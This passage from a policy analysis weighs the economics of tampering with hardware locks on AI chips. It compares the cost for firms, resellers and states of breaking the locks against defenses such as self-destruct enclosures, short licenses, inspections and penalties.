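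A lock could still stop a state that was unable or unwilling to raise the money to break it. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if defeating it costs more than some attackers can spend, and tamper-proof if it costs more than any relevant attacker can spend. Spending $1 billion on a break would reach the limit of the largest type of state operation that RAND describes. But the state would have good reason to raise that limit, because the break would save it about $29 billion compared with gray-market prices.

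The $375,000 price is less reliable for the two larger attackers. To sell 20,000 chips at that price, the reseller would need buyers to spend $7.5 billion, so the price would probably fall. At $130,000 per chip, a reseller with a $1 billion fixed cost would barely break even. The state could not buy 100,000 unlocked B300s at $375,000, because they would provide almost half as much compute as all smugglers brought into China in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. It might have to either break the locks or go without the compute, in which case the most it would pay to break them is what it thinks the compute is worth.

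### How far the prices move the answer

The next table shows how high the fixed cost must be to deter each attacker at different prices. The $150,000 price is what a small buyer might pay an American reseller for a B300, and the $103,000 price is the equivalent cost of renting one abroad for two years.

| Locked chip | Alternative | Firm | Reseller | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $69,000 | $375,000 | $296 million | $5.9 billion | $30 billion |
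| $150,000 | $375,000 | $206 million | $4.1 billion | $21 billion |
| $69,000 | $200,000 | $121 million | $2.4 billion | $12 billion |
| $150,000 | $200,000 | $31 million | $620 million | $3.1 billion |
| $69,000 | $103,000 | $24 million | $480 million | $2.4 billion |
| $150,000 | $103,000 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

When locked chips cost $69,000 each, lowering the cost of the alternative from $375,000 to $103,000 cuts the fixed cost needed to deter tampering by a factor of twelve. A break with a fixed cost of $1 billion would then deter the reseller, but still not the state. The number of chips matters even more, because deterring the state always takes a fixed cost 100 times as high as deterring the firm.

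A government would have trouble finding out whether a lock met these targets. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's AI chips, but no one will offer a prize as large as $30 billion.

### Required per-chip cost and yield

The per-chip cost and the yield affect every attacker equally, however many chips they want. If applying the break costs almost nothing, an attacker pays $69,000 for each chip, compared with $375,000 for the alternative. The attack therefore saves money as long as more than about 18% of the chips survive ($69,000 divided by $375,000).

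A lock doesn't have to destroy that many chips if the break is also expensive to apply. The table shows how much applying the break would have to cost, per chip attacked, to make it unprofitable at every scale.

| Share of chips that survive | Alternative costs $375,000 | Alternative costs $200,000 | Alternative costs $103,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $306,000 | $131,000 | $34,000 |
| 90% | $268,500 | $111,000 | $23,700 |
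| 50% | $118,500 | $31,000 | None |
| 25% | $25,000 | None | None |

"None" means the ruined chips alone make the attack unprofitable. If locked chips cost $150,000 instead of $69,000 and the alternative cost $375,000, the attack would stop being profitable at a yield of 40%. With locked chips at $69,000, if the price in China rose to the $560,000 that one trader predicted, the yield would have to fall below about 12% to make the attack unprofitable.

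Laboratories could test these targets more easily than they could test a fixed cost. They could buy 50 chips for about $3.5 million, attack them, and record how long each attempt took and how many chips survived. The results would probably overstate the lock's resistance, because attackers get better with practice. Chips ruined while learning the method only add to the fixed cost, so the relevant yield is the share of chips that would survive an experienced team's attacks.

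The targets apply only to physical attacks, since a software break would cost almost nothing per chip and ruin hardly any.

### Chips the attacker already owns

The $69,000 purchase price deters an attacker who would have to buy the chips, but it matters to one who already owns them only when the attack destroys a chip. If one chip in ten doesn't survive and each costs $69,000 to replace, the owner loses about $7,700 per working chip. Adding the cost of applying the break brings the total to about $9,900, compared with $78,900 for an attacker who had to buy the chips.

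Suppose the state has 100,000 governed chips in use under a treaty, and a six-month lead in AI is worth $2.5 billion to it, or 1% of the military budget in the earlier example. That is $25,000 per chip. The state wouldn't buy locked chips at $69,000 each to gain this lead, even if breaking them cost nothing. If it already owned the chips, breaking them would be worthwhile at a fixed cost of up to $1.5 billion.

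Self-destruction is a stronger deterrent in this case, because the owner has useful chips to lose and less to gain from unlocking each one. If the attack cost almost nothing per chip, it would stop being profitable if fewer than about 73% of the chips survived. The deterrent weakens as the chips age. If each were worth only $38,000, as a two-year-old chip was in the earlier example of falling rents, survival would have to fall below 60% to make the attack unprofitable.

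An owner with no lawful use for a chip, such as one whose license has expired and won't be renewed, risks almost nothing by attacking it, because the chip is worth only what someone will pay for it as it is. If we ignore that resale value and the fixed cost, an attack costing $2,000 per chip would be worth trying even if only one chip in a hundred survived, since each success would cost $200,000 and save $375,000.

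### What the defender can change

The defender's options affect different terms in the break-even formula:

| Option | Effect on the attacker | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of separate locks on each chip | Raises the per-chip cost and lowers the yield | A little chip area and a more complicated licensing system |
| Self-destruction on tampering | Lowers the yield | False alarms and difficult repairs |
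| Several different lock designs | Reduces the number of chips each break unlocks | More design and testing |
| Short licenses | Reduces what a stolen or leftover license is worth | Shutdowns when renewal fails |
| Inspection | Raises the chance of punishment | Staff time, access and loss of secrecy |
| Penalties | Raises the cost of being caught | Punishment for honest mistakes |
| Closing other routes | Makes the alternative more expensive, so a break is worth more | Less choice and higher prices |

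Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that users would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support from senior leaders. On a $69,000 chip, 5% is about $3,500. That is a small amount to spend on tamper resistance meant to cost an attacker over $250,000, but an honest company with 100,000 chips would pay nearly $350 million.

Petrie suggests making his off-switch blocks riskier to edit by putting the security circuits right next to the circuits they control, so that a slip while disabling a security circuit would damage the circuit it controls. In the earlier example of 5,000 edits, the attack cost $250,000 per chip and 61% of the chips survived. At that yield, a cost of $160,000 per chip would be enough to make the attack unprofitable, so the design could meet the target in theory.

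O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that one break works on only a fraction of chips. This helps most with a fleet that already exists. In the treaty example, breaking five unrelated designs at just over $300 million each would exceed the state's $1.5 billion limit, if it needed all 100,000 chips. A reseller buying new chips could choose the design easiest to break.

### Self-destruction, false alarms and repairs

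Commercial tamper-responsive enclosures already exist for small security processors. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices from IBM and Private Machines hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the barrier has to let cooling air or liquid through without letting in an attacker's tools.

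The enclosure also has to avoid destroying chips by mistake. Suppose one chip in a thousand triggers a false alarm each year. An operator with 58,000 B300s would lose 58 chips a year, worth about $4 million, including about 16 chips during a 100-day training run. That would be tolerable, since Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions of all kinds in 54 days, according to Petrie and Aarne. If one chip in a hundred triggered a false alarm each year, the operator would lose 580 chips worth $40 million, more than it would lose to normal failures at the Delta supercomputer's failure rate. If 72 chips shared an enclosure, each false alarm would destroy about $5 million of hardware.

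Erasing a secret key that the chip needs in order to start would be less wasteful than permanently destroying the chip, because the manufacturer could presumably restore it after a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might also be able to restore it. If the key protected only the chip's firmware, a single rogue employee could leak a copy of the firmware that could be used to restore every chip of that model. Permanent destruction avoids this problem but makes false alarms much more expensive.

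Sealed enclosures make ordinary repairs difficult too. At Delta's replacement rate for H100s, a rack of 72 would have about three failures in five years. An owner who couldn't open the rack would need about six spare chips to have a 95% chance of keeping 72 working. That is 8% more chips, before accounting for failed cables or pumps, and Petrie and Aarne think users would accept 5% under regulation. They say spares would work better in a rack where every chip connects to central switches, like Nvidia's NVL72, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

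The self-destruct mechanism could also be used as a weapon. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing the system could add a hidden way to sabotage other countries' chips. Destroying 100,000 B300s would cost their owner $6.9 billion. A foreign buyer would want to inspect the design before accepting it.

### How long a license should last

A stolen B300 with a three-month license could earn almost $10,000, net of running costs, before the license ran out. With a one-week license, it could earn about $750. Shorter licenses therefore make stolen chips less valuable, unless the thief can remove the license check.

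Short licenses are riskier for honest users. A licensing server outage that stopped 10,000 B300s would cost about $1.7 million a day in lost rent. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to give operators time to restore the connection or deliver new licenses another way, such as by satellite or on a physical storage device. Losing every copy of the key that signs the licenses would be worse, because the chips would stop permanently. He suggests keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, but each backup is another target for thieves.

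Remote disablement is also politically difficult. Ansari identifies sovereignty as the main objection, since many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that much leverage. Shorter licenses increase that leverage, because an authority that renewed them daily could shut down another country's data centers within a day. Several countries could share control of renewals, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

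### Inspection and penalties

An attacker who fears discovery must weigh the risk of getting caught as well as the cost of tampering. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, under which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain.

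In the treaty example, a break with a fixed cost of $100 million would leave the state a net gain of about $1.4 billion. If the state also risked losing a million license renewals, estimated earlier as a loss of $39 billion a year, a 4% chance of losing one year's use would be enough to deter it. Without inspections, deterring it would take a fixed cost of $1.5 billion. The calculation assumes that the other parties would follow through on refusing to renew the licenses and that the break wouldn't also bypass the licensing.

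The effect of a fine also depends on whether it is flat or charged per chip. With a 30% chance of getting caught, a flat fine of $100 million adds an expected cost of $30,000 per chip for the firm with 1,000 chips, but only $300 per chip for an attacker with 100,000. A fine of $1 million per chip adds $300,000 per chip for both, enough to make the break unprofitable at the prices in the first table. A per-chip fine therefore works like a higher per-chip cost of tampering, provided a court can collect it.

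Inspectors may not need to examine the silicon. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses guards and inspections to confirm that devices are correctly wired and installed. It treats tamper-evident seals as one of several layers of protection. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were reportedly breakable, but think it would be hard to break the seals on a large share of a data center's chips undetected, especially with cameras running all day.

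Ansari considers physical inspection deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. The regime in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) goes further, combining ongoing physical access for inspectors with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors still can't verify what a chip is doing, the chip stays off and they keep checking that it is off. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would cost some money and physical security might cost a lot. Companies would also have to let outsiders into buildings that contain their most valuable secrets.

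### Closing other routes

When a firm that could rent compute for the equivalent of $103,000 has to pay $375,000 instead, the fixed cost of tampering must rise from $24 million to $296 million to deter it. A government that shuts down smugglers or foreign rentals therefore needs stronger tamper resistance.

Some routes around a chip lock may be impossible to close. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that if an agreement covered smaller amounts of compute, authorities could still prevent violations at known facilities, but finding hidden ones would become intractable. A lock on new chips might therefore hold while a small secret site kept running on old ones. Offering a lawful alternative, as Microsoft did with the Xbox One's developer mode, would reduce the incentive to tamper, but only for users the government is willing to supply.

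### The right standard for each setting

The three adversarial settings in the 2024 CNAS study differ in how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught. As O'Gara and colleagues quote the study, attackers in a minimally adversarial setting spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial amounts but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large amounts and don't care about being discovered.

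| Setting | Typical attacker | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | An established cloud company in a friendly country | Signed firmware, seals and occasional inspections |
| Covertly adversarial | A developer hiding a training run, or a state secretly cheating on a treaty | Strong tamper evidence, random inspections and a penalty larger than the gain |
| Openly adversarial | The owner of diverted chips in China, or a state that has left a treaty | Self-destruction or a very high per-chip cost, with no software break |

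In the minimally adversarial setting, the lock mainly has to prevent cheap software tampering and make physical tampering visible. An established company has contracts and a reputation to protect, so even a modest risk of being caught could deter it from tampering to save money on a few hundred chips. Expensive self-destructing enclosures would mostly hurt honest users, who would lose chips to false alarms.

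Tamper evidence also suits the covertly adversarial setting, but it has to be much better. Petrie and Aarne expect a covert state operation to involve hundreds of specialists, who might be able to reseal an enclosure convincingly. Inspectors would need to choose chips at random and check for missing ones. Rewards for whistleblowers would also help, because each person who knows about the tampering might report it.

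When the attacker is openly hostile and a broken seal deters nobody, the lock has to make chips unprofitable to unlock. If the buyer's alternative costs $375,000, the lock must destroy more than 82% of the chips attacked, make the attack cost about $270,000 per chip when 90% of them survive, or combine some of both. No public test shows that any lock on an AI chip meets either target. A government that needs to keep compute from an openly hostile state therefore can't yet replace export controls with a lock.

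A chip's setting can also change during its life. Under the staged approach that CNAS proposes, chips sold in the early stages will keep only the physical protection they had when they left the factory. If a friendly country's data center resells them to a smuggler, or its government abandons a treaty, seals that were adequate at sale will no longer protect them.
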